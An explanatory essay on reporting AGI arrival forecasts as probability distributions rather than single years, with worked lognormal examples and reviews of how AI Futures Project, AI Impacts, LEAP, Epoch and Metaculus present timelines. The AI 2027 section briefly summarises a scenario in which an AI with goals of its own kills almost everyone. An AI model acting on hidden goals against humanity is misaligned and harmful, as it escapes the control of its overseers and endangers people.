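# Communicating AGI forecasts as probability distributions instead of single dates

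## What a forecast of AGI's arrival date contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when developers will first reach AGI or a related milestone. AI researchers, heads of AI companies and specialist forecasting groups publish timelines, and people use them to decide how urgently to regulate AI and whether a ten-year project is still worth starting.

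Most forecasters assign probabilities to a range of dates, with some chance that AGI arrives within a year or two, more over the following years, and the rest spread over the decades after that. The public usually hears only one year. That may be the most likely year, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, or an average, and these can differ by several years within the same forecast.

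Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses as an example Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Kokotajlo co-wrote AI 2027, a dated story of very fast AI progress that many readers took for a prediction. He thought 2028 was the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. He gave even odds of arrival by 2030, a 10% chance of arrival within about a year, and a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. A journalist who asked him for "the year" could have reported either 2028 or 2030, and either answer would have left out the chance of arrival after 2050.

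### The curve and the numbers people take from it

Forecasters draw such a spread as either a density curve or a cumulative curve, which contain the same information. A density curve has dates along the bottom, and its height shows how likely each date is relative to the others. The probability of arrival between two dates is the area under the curve between them, not the curve's height, and the whole area comes to 100%. A cumulative curve shows, for each date, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. It can only rise or stay level, and it climbs fastest where the density curve is highest.

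The peak of the density curve is the mode. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines the "modal year" as the year its forecasters think most likely for a milestone. That year can still be unlikely, because if the probability is spread over thirty or forty years, the modal year may hold only an eighth of it.

The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, where the cumulative curve reaches 50%. The curve reaches 10% at the 10th percentile and 90% at the 90th. The span between those two dates is the 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance that the milestone arrives before it and a 10% chance that it arrives after.

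The mean, or expected value, is the average of all the possible dates, each weighted by its probability. It is the least robust of the summaries, because a small chance of a very late date can make it much later. If a forecaster gives even a 5% chance that nobody ever builds AGI, the forecast has no finite mean, though its median changes little.

Forecasts of AGI's arrival are almost never symmetrical, so their mode, median and mean usually fall on different dates, and it matters which one a newspaper prints. On a symmetrical bell curve, all three would fall on the same date.

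### Why arrival forecasts lean to the right

If AGI has not arrived yet, its date cannot lie in the past. If a forecaster's median is five years away, AGI can arrive at most five years before that median, but it could arrive twenty or fifty years after it. Half of her probability falls within the next five years and the rest is spread over all the years that follow, so the curve is concentrated near the present and has a long tail to the right.

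Very simple assumptions give the same shape. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that leaves out almost everything about how AI works. The model treats each year as another attempt at AGI, with a fixed but unknown chance of success. It starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events nobody has yet seen, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(N + 2) after N failures. Counting from 1956, when the Dartmouth Conference founded AI as a field, there had been 65 failures by 2021, so the chance for 2022 was 1 in 67, or about 1.5%.

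The cumulative curve for each year is 1 minus the product of the yearly chances of failure up to that point. With Laplace's rule, the product simplifies to 66/(66 + X), which is the chance of still having no AGI after X more years. That puts the 10th percentile about 7 years away, the median 66 years away and the 90th percentile 594 years away. The distribution is skewed toward later dates partly because AGI can't arrive in the past and partly because the yearly chance is unknown. A long run of failures is evidence that the problem is hard, so the chance assigned to each further year keeps shrinking and the tail thins very slowly.

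Davidson did not treat those figures as a serious forecast, and nobody should. Under Laplace's rule, the people at Dartmouth would have given AGI even odds of arriving within a year. Davidson replaced the rule's starting chance with a lower one, based on the record of other ambitious technologies, and also tried counting attempts by computing power and by research effort. Epoch AI reports that his combined result reached 10% in about 2044 and did not reach 50% until after 2100. The model doesn't account for how capable current systems are, which is now a severe weakness, and its dates have aged badly, but the argument about shape doesn't depend on those dates.

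A forecaster who wants a ready-made curve of this kind often picks the lognormal, which makes arrival in less than half the median time exactly as likely as arrival in more than twice the median time. In the discussion of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts from the group Samotsvety, one participant gives this as the reason for choosing it, since a forecaster seems about as likely to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Nobody can check this judgement against past cases, because no AGI has arrived yet. The lognormal is still a more sensible default than a bell curve, which would put some of the probability before today.

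### A worked example

Take an invented forecaster who measures time in years from the day of her forecast. Her curve is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the number of years follows an ordinary bell curve. Two numbers fix it: the median, here 5 years, and σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the logarithm, here 1. A larger σ means a wider and more lopsided forecast. The other summaries follow from these formulas:

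- mode = median × exp(−σ²) = 5 × exp(−1) ≈ 1.8 years
- mean = median × exp(σ²/2) = 5 × exp(0.5) ≈ 8.2 years
- 10th percentile = median × exp(−1.28σ) ≈ 1.4 years
- 90th percentile = median × exp(1.28σ) ≈ 18 years

The 1.28 comes from the bell curve, which has a tenth of its area more than 1.28 standard deviations below its centre and another tenth as far above it. On the logarithmic scale, the mode lies σ² below the median, which is σ standard deviations. Here σ is 1, so the chance that AGI has arrived by the mode is about 16%, the share of a bell curve that lies more than one standard deviation below its centre.

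| Summary | Years from the forecast date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.4 | 10% |
| Mode | 1.8 | 16% |
| Median | 5 | 50% |
| Mean | 8.2 | 69% |
| 90th percentile | 18 | 90% |

So the same person, on the same day, can truthfully name a date under two years away, five years away or more than eight years away. (The table holds only for the day she makes the forecast, because every year that passes without AGI changes it.) If she names her mode, she is giving a date by which she thinks AGI will probably not exist, with odds of about 5 to 1 against. Even the most likely twelve-month period, the second year, has a probability of just under 13%, and the third year is almost as likely.

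The median is a fairer summary, but it doesn't show how wide the distribution is. Ord guesses that almost everyone would hear "4 years" as something like "between 3 and 5 years", though he cites no study for this. If he is right, a reader who hears "five years" from the invented forecaster will think of a range from four to six years, which the forecaster gives a probability of only 16%.

She can also use the same curve to make two statements that seem to conflict. She can say that AGI could well arrive within two years (18%), and that it is more likely to take over ten years than under two (24% against 18%). Forethought's essay suggests that much of the public dispute over timelines has this form, with people who worry about AI focusing on an early arrival because it would matter most, and more conservative voices focusing on the larger probability of a later one. That seems right, though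 there are also real disagreements, as the next case shows.

The invented forecast is not unusually vague. Kokotajlo's, for example, had a 10th percentile about 1 year out, a median about 4 years out and a 90th percentile more than 25 years out. His median was about four times his 10th percentile, and his 90th percentile was more than six times his median. Those two ratios would be equal in a lognormal distribution, so his late tail was longer than a lognormal allows.

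### The same year for different milestones

Two forecasters can both give 2030 as their median for AGI and still disagree, because they are predicting different events. AGI has no agreed definition, and the proposed definitions would be met years apart.

Ord compares forecasts by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to come in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. The forecasts are nearly two decades apart partly because Amodei named his most likely years, while Erdil gave an even-odds date. Amodei also described what a system can do, while Erdil's milestone requires machines to be able to take over a whole category of jobs. These differences don't explain the whole gap. In February 2025 Amodei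 wrote that AI resembling a country of geniuses would come "almost certainly no later than 2030", which no reasonable adjustment of terms can reconcile with a median of 2045.

The AI Futures Project names its milestones and forecasts each separately. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI that the leading AI company would keep using for coding even if that meant losing its human programmers. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a more advanced milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and is the group's nearest equivalent to AGI. A headline that says "AGI by 2028" could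 be based on a forecast for any of the three.

A single forecaster's date for AGI can shift by years depending on the milestone chosen. Shane Legg, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including the creation of new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it. Both "Legg expects AGI in 2028" and "Legg expects AGI in the early 2030s" would therefore be defensible headlines.

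Other people forecast events that are not capabilities. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists what his circle may mean by "timelines". The events range from the first system with some stated ability, through the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, to the death of everyone. Ord forecasts "transformative AI", loosely AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

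Naming the milestone makes a forecast less ambiguous, but some ambiguity remains. Ord expects that even after AI has passed a person's preferred threshold, that person may struggle to say in which year it happened. This vagueness matters little when the event is thirty years away and the forecast spans decades, but it matters more when the event may be two years away, because the range of dates that could fit the definition is then as long as the time until the event.

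### The same year under different conditions

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption is true, while an unconditional forecast also covers the cases in which it is false.

On 10 November 2026 the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave its authors' unanimous forecast that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". It also gave TED-AI between a 35% and a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The summary states both the milestone and the condition, but the headline omits them and says that the intelligence explosion looks set to happen "in 2027 after all". Anyone who read only the headline would not know that the forecast was conditional.

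The condition matters here because Lifland and colleagues go on to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would make the assumption false. If governments or companies followed this advice and SAR did not appear in 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong, because it did not cover that case. Mowshowitz, who puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, likewise notes that collective action to limit the pace of progress would lengthen these timelines.

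Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one takes two more numbers: the chance that the condition fails, and the chance of arrival if it does. Suppose the invented forecaster's 50% within five years assumes no deliberate slowdown. Suppose she also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown, and a 20% chance of AGI within five years if one happens. Her unconditional probability is then

0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.41.

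If a forecaster's median is five years based on the technology alone, accounting for politics can change it. Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology can therefore report different years because only one of them included politics in the forecast, and a reader who sees only the years cannot tell why they differ.

A less visible condition is that the forecaster's model is correct. The AI Futures Project separates its models' outputs from its members' "all-things-considered" forecasts, which adjust for what the models may have missed. In April 2025, two versions of its model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone that precedes AGI. Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, had a later median of 2030. According to the AI Futures Project, he had allowed for the possibility that the model was flawed or left something out.

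### Shane Legg's forecast

Legg had already put most of this into a forecast in December 2009. Earlier in the 2000s, he had simply predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. Legg (2009) reports in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that when he set out his beliefs systematically, his mode was still about 2025, but his expected value was 2028. He explained that he had not become more pessimistic, and that the probability he assigned to the years between 2030 and 2040 raised the average. He gave a 90% region of 2018 to 2036 and predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny that it had.

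In 2011, Shane Legg left his forecast from two years earlier unchanged and named its shape, a log-normal distribution. He summarized it with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, and added the condition that nothing crazy, such as a nuclear war, happened. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read this wording back to him more than a decade later in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*.

Legg's mode and mean are enough to recover the rest of his distribution. For a lognormal, the mean divided by the mode is exp(1.5σ²). If the years run from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years out and the mean 16, so σ is about 0.37. The median then falls in about 2027, and the chance of AGI by the modal year is about 36%. Legg's mode and mean are only three years apart because his forecast is much narrower than the invented one, which has a σ of 1. His 2009 figures fit a lognormal less well. A lognormal with that mode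 and mean would have a 90% region of roughly 2020 to 2040, so his stated upper limit of 2036 was about four years too early for the distribution he later named.

In the comments under the 2009 post, Carl Shulman questioned the narrowness of Legg's forecast, asking whether people with comparable knowledge would give similarly clustered dates. If they would not, he argued, Legg needed a good explanation of why they had reached different conclusions to justify putting 90% on an eighteen-year window. Legg answered that the very few people he knew who followed both theoretical neuroscience and AGI had roughly similar estimates, but conceded that this was quite likely a selection effect. Ord's case for broad timelines rests on the same point. When well-informed people disagree this much, anyone who gives a narrow distribution is assigning very little chance to the others being right.

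By the time of the podcast, Legg was putting the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, though the episode's title, "2028 AGI", left out the probability. He told Patel that he would not be surprised if AGI hadn't happened by then, since research often runs into unexpected problems. He expected someone to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, and planned to reply, "Come on, I said 50% chance."

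## How AI forecasting groups present their timelines

Unlike Shane Legg, who reported only his own beliefs, a forecasting group has to combine the answers of many people, or thousands of runs of a computer model, and then decide which numbers to display. The groups do this so differently that their published years are often different kinds of number. For example, 2030 may be a pooled estimate from forecasting websites, 2042 an average of researchers' survey answers, and 2050 a median that applies only if AGI arrives this century.

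### Open Philanthropy and Epoch AI

The older format is a table or curve of probability by year, and its best-known examples come from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2020 its researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power developers would need to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when they would have it. She counted better algorithms as extra computing power. The chance that developers have enough computing power by a given year is roughly the chance that they could have built the system by then, so the method directly produces a cumulative curve. Cotra's milestone was "transformative AI", which she defined as AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her median was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

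Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, summarized his view in one sentence, giving transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and about two-thirds by 2100. Eli Lifland held a similar view in 2021 and quotes these figures in the AI Futures Project's record of his past forecasts. Three probabilities don't specify the whole distribution, but they make it hard to mistake 2060 for a single predicted date, and they show about a one-third chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never.

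Tom Davidson's model of repeated attempts gave a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044. Davidson later built a second model in which AI speeds up its own development. It divides AI research into tasks and estimates how much more computing power and algorithmic progress developers would need to go from automating 20% of those tasks to automating all of them. With Davidson's settings, the model's median was 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data on computing power and algorithms move that median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, so neither 2040 nor Cotra's 2050 is a current forecast.

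Epoch AI has built similar models. Its Direct Approach uses scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and its performance, to estimate how much computing power developers need for transformative AI. With Epoch's default inputs, it gives a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports these figures and notes that the inputs extrapolate historical trends and do not represent the all-things-considered view of Epoch's staff. Another Epoch model, GATE, gives 2034 for AGI when every input is at its median.

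Epoch's models don't represent an official Epoch forecast. Ege Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work was his own estimate, and a headline such as "Epoch predicts AGI in 2036" would wrongly present a calculator's default output as the institute's judgement.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has an interactive model on its website, where visitors can change the inputs and see how the predicted dates change. The model uses Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for each uncertain input from a range chosen by a forecaster, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this many times. The model's probability that a milestone arrives by a given date is the share of runs in which it does. The project's forecast pages also show density curves for its individual members.

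In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive, which they define as an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers. They used three methods, which extrapolated the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, the revenue of AI companies, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster weighted the methods, and their model combined them.

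A simplified version of the uplift method fits in a few lines. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI currently made programmers twice as fast, that the uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

months to arrival = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21.

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The calculation used Kokotajlo's median for each of the three inputs, so the result may differ from the median of the forecast his full ranges would produce.

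The AI Futures Project lists three summaries of its forecasts: the modal year, the median arrival date, and the "arrival date with median parameters", which comes from a single run with every input set to its median. This last date can differ from both the mode and the median.

If a model had only one uncertain input, and a higher value always meant a later date, a single run with that input at its median would give the median date of the simulations, because half of the dates would fall on each side. This may not hold when several uncertain inputs combine. In an invented example, AI has to pass through two stages, each independently and with equal probability taking 1, 2 or 4 years. Each stage has a median of 2 years, so a run at the medians predicts arrival after 4 years. But the nine equally likely combinations add up to 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 8 years, with a median of 5. The median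 of the simulations is a year later because a slow stage adds more time than a fast one saves.

A single run also uses only one answer to each question on which the forecaster is divided. In the model's December 2025 version, improvements in AI's research judgement alone can create a feedback loop in which each doubling of research speed is quicker than the last. This loop appears in 38% of the simulations and can make the later milestones arrive much sooner, but it is absent from the median case. With its inputs at their medians, the model's April 2025 predecessor gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if the trend in task length was itself speeding up, and September 2028 if the trend was exponential.

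The run with median inputs is still useful because it shows one consistent course of events and makes the effect of changing an input easy to see. But it is easy to mistake for a forecast, and it was the first thing visitors to the site saw, at first with Lifland's inputs and later with Kokotajlo's. Several newspapers compared it with the modal year behind AI 2027.

The three summaries leave open how far to trust the model, and the group's members make that judgement in their all-things-considered forecasts. Their adjustments vary in direction. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and the possibility that AI companies would run short of training data. His 90th percentile moved from 2062 to 2085. For Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the group's nearest equivalent to AGI, he set his median about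 a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of the milestone by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

The August 2026 update displayed the members' all-things-considered forecasts for the Automated Coder as three density curves on the same chart, labelled with these percentiles:

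| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

The three forecasters nearly agreed about how soon the Automated Coder could arrive, with 10th percentiles within five months of each other, but disagreed about how late it might be, with 90th percentiles forty years apart. Their medians show little of this pattern, and an average of the medians would show none of it. All three forecasts were conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

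The group's November forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher has since replaced these dates, and the public got a shorter version of it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens with quotations from prominent people in AI safety. The first is Kokotajlo's remark about 2027, which includes no probability or condition. Kokotajlo chose that wording, so the press is not solely responsible for the missing percentiles.

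### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks many more people. Since 2016 it has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth and newest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, which is a long time in AI.

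The survey has two versions of its timeline questions. In one, respondents see fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and name the year in which the chance of a milestone reaches each one. The other lists fixed years, and respondents give the chance that AI will have reached the milestone by then. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that respondents are randomly assigned one version and keep it throughout the survey to reduce confusion.

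Surveys can ask for the year when the chance of AGI reaches a given level, or for the chance of AGI by a given year. Both questions ask for points on the same cumulative curve, so the answers should agree. A researcher who thinks the chance reaches 50% in 2045 should answer "2045" to the first question and "50%" when the second asks about 2045. But people who are given fixed years tend to give lower probabilities, which imply later dates. The AI Futures Project calls the framing effects in the 2023 survey "huge" and treats them as a sign that most of the experts had not thought deeply about forecasting AGI.

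AI Impacts noticed the problem in its early rounds and has kept both versions of the question, partly to compare results between surveys. It fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The headline year is when the average curve reaches 50%, so it depends partly on how many people received each version. Averaging gives a consistent series over time, but it can't show which version is closer to what the researchers believe.

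The choice of milestone changes the forecast even more. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means that machines could do the same for every occupation. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability for each milestone.

| Survey round | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
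|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the figures for 2022 and 2023. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round. According to Portfolio, the date for all tasks has moved 19 years earlier since 2016, when it was 2061. In the newest round, asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the date by almost three times that amount.

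The order of the two dates is also odd. Jobs are made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it half a century later. According to the newest survey, it isn't clear why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and wording may contribute. One guess is that "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon or a judge, while "task" makes them picture something smaller.

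AI Impacts drew individual forecasts as thin lines in its charts of the 2023 results to show how widely people disagreed. For the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported median waits for full automation of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. These are round numbers that double at each step, which suggests that people were giving an order of magnitude and had no particular decade in mind.

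Headlines tend to report the date for all tasks. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* kept the probability in the title, and its article also covered occupations. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* dropped the 50%, so a reader can't tell from the title that 2047 was the even-odds date. "Could" is accurate, but it would have been equally accurate for 2027, the year with a 10% chance in the same survey.

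*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, credits such surveys with capturing the beliefs of people who know the technical work directly. It also warns that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about their own field, and that changing the wording of a question can substantially change the results. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers take seriously the possibility of AGI within a few decades, but much weaker evidence that it will arrive in 2042 rather than 2035 or 2060.

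### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all.

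The definition of AGI required a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system could cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If it happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's own heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". That sounds like even odds by 2050, but the 50% applies only to the futures in which the panel agrees that AGI has arrived by 2100. The unconditional chance is

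0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

The same multiplication works for the other dates:

| Date | Chance by then if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the panel's conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives a date of about 2057. Leaving out the condition makes the panel's forecast look about seven years earlier than it is. The superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, and their conditional median was 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is roughly 40%.

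"Roughly" is necessary because the panelist with the middle answer to the first question may not have the middle answer to the second, so multiplying the two medians doesn't always give the panel's true median. For example, three hypothetical panelists might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 70% and 20% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 47.5%, 56% and 10%, with a median of 47.5%. With other answers, the true median could be lower than the product of the two medians. Only the institute has the individual responses needed to calculate the exact figure, which it could do by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

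The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which differs slightly from whether AGI exists. The panel might take years to recognize AGI, or might never agree about a system that meets the definition. The institute had a similar difficulty in 2025, when LEAP asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of several scenarios as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, but an expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose a scenario has not said that the scenario has a 23% chance. After readers objected, the institute restored the wording of the question.

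A median year for the whole panel also hides both the experts' uncertainty about their own answers and the disagreement between them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for about half of the total variation across all of LEAP's questions. A chart of every expert's median year would show only the disagreement, while the uncertainty would appear only in a chart of one typical expert's curve.

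Another LEAP question avoids the problem of a single arrival date by fixing the year at 2040 and asking how important AI will be by then. Panelists spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, a 24% chance that it will be a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will reach the highest level, comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these give about a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, which readers can understand without a definition of AGI.

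The panel's dates may be too late. In the same survey wave, experts forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, and with more than seven months of the year left, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. One benchmark can't show that 2050 is wrong for a milestone as broad as LEAP's AGI, but it is a reason to read the early part of the distribution with care.

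### Metaculus and prediction markets

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can forecast when AI will reach a milestone. Each user enters a probability distribution over dates. The site combines these into a community forecast, giving more weight to recent entries, and displays the median and the interquartile range (the 25th to 75th percentile). Readers can also view the density or cumulative curve and see how the community median has changed over time, but news reports mostly quote the median.

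The interquartile range covers only half of the probability, so it makes a forecast look narrower than an 80% interval does. The invented forecaster in the previous section, whose median was 5 years, had an 80% interval of 1.4 to 18 years, but her interquartile range is 2.5 to 9.8 years, less than half as wide. Someone who compares Metaculus's interquartile range with the AI Futures Project's range, which runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, could easily conclude that the Metaculus community is more certain, even if the two distributions were identical.

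Metaculus also has several AGI questions with different criteria. In 2020 Lifland's median there for "weakly general AI" was 2041, and he thinks his date for AGI itself was probably later. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The AI Futures Project later translated this into a median of "maybe something like 2070". The translation is uncertain because one point on a cumulative curve is compatible with many medians, depending on the shape of the rest of the curve.

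Prediction markets usually start from a fixed date. A contract might pay one dollar if developers announce AGI before 2030, and nothing if they don't. If it trades at 35 cents, people read the price as a 35% chance. Contracts with different deadlines give several points on the cumulative probability curve. For example, prices of 20 cents for 2028 and 35 cents for 2030 imply a 15% chance of arrival between the two deadlines. Market forecasts are therefore naturally reported as the probability of AGI by a given year, which is harder to misread than a year alone.

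A contract's price is a weaker guide to what traders believe when the deadline is distant, because their money is tied up until the contract pays out. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and she could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents to her today, so she would pay at most 34 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by then, and the same for one that pays if it doesn't. If the two contracts together cost a dollar, she has no reason to trade when the first is priced between 34 and 66 cents. Unless the market pays interest on the stakes, the price of a long-dated contract can stay far from what traders believe. Manifold users trade with play money, so they don't forgo real interest, but a long bet still ties up a balance they could use on other questions.

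In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited an aggregate of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts that reached a 50% probability of AGI by 2030. Pooling forecasts can cancel out some individual errors, but it can't reconcile questions that define AGI differently. The 2030 date is therefore a median for a mixture of events, some of which could happen years before the others.

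## AI 2027: how a most likely year was read as a prediction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is the AI Futures Project's best-known forecast. It describes the next few years of AI as a story in dated episodes. In the story, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, comes close to automating programming by early 2027. Its AIs then speed up the research that produces the next AIs. Within about a year, this feedback loop, the "intelligence explosion", leads to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing despite signs that its AI has goals of its own, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down, switches to a safer design and keeps control.

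Many readers remembered the year more than anything else. Journalists and critics treated 2027 first as the authors' prediction and later as one they had withdrawn. The authors say that none of their median forecasts was as early as 2027 when they published.

### Why the story kept its year

Eli Lifland recalls in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he wrote the scenario's first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2027 and Lifland's was 2038. They used Kokotajlo's date because he led the project and wanted the scenario to represent his view. One of his co-authors later defended this choice, arguing that giving one person the final say works better than deciding by committee.

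The team wrote the story one period at a time, scrapped it and started again, and had a full draft by December 2024. In February 2025, during editing, Kokotajlo announced that his median had moved to 2028. He credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would reach the top score on a benchmark of research tasks and then added time for the skills the benchmark leaves out. By April, Lifland's median had come down to 2031.

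The year in the title, 2027, was the median forecast when the authors chose it. By publication it was no longer the median, but Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year (the mode). The authors considered moving the whole story back by a year but decided against it. Kokotajlo explained that the rewrite would have taken a lot of time and hardly changed the story's implications, and that they would have done it if their model had made 2027 look implausible.

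An invented forecast with the same mode and median illustrates this. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving in the rest of that year, 14% in 2026, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 46% later or never. Her modal year is 2027 and her median falls in late 2028. If she writes a story in which AGI arrives in 2027, her most likely year, she still thinks there is a 63% chance that it won't arrive by the end of that year.

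### What the authors disclosed

The authors disclosed the later medians in two places on launch day. One was the first footnote on the scenario's website, attached to a sentence near the top that calls the story their "best guess". Kokotajlo has since cited that footnote as the place where they told readers that their medians were somewhat later than 2027.

The other was Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario in livelier prose. Its subtitle was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered, "Sort of no." He said that Kokotajlo's median had shifted to 2028 and that other members, himself included, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because "it would be annoying to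 change".

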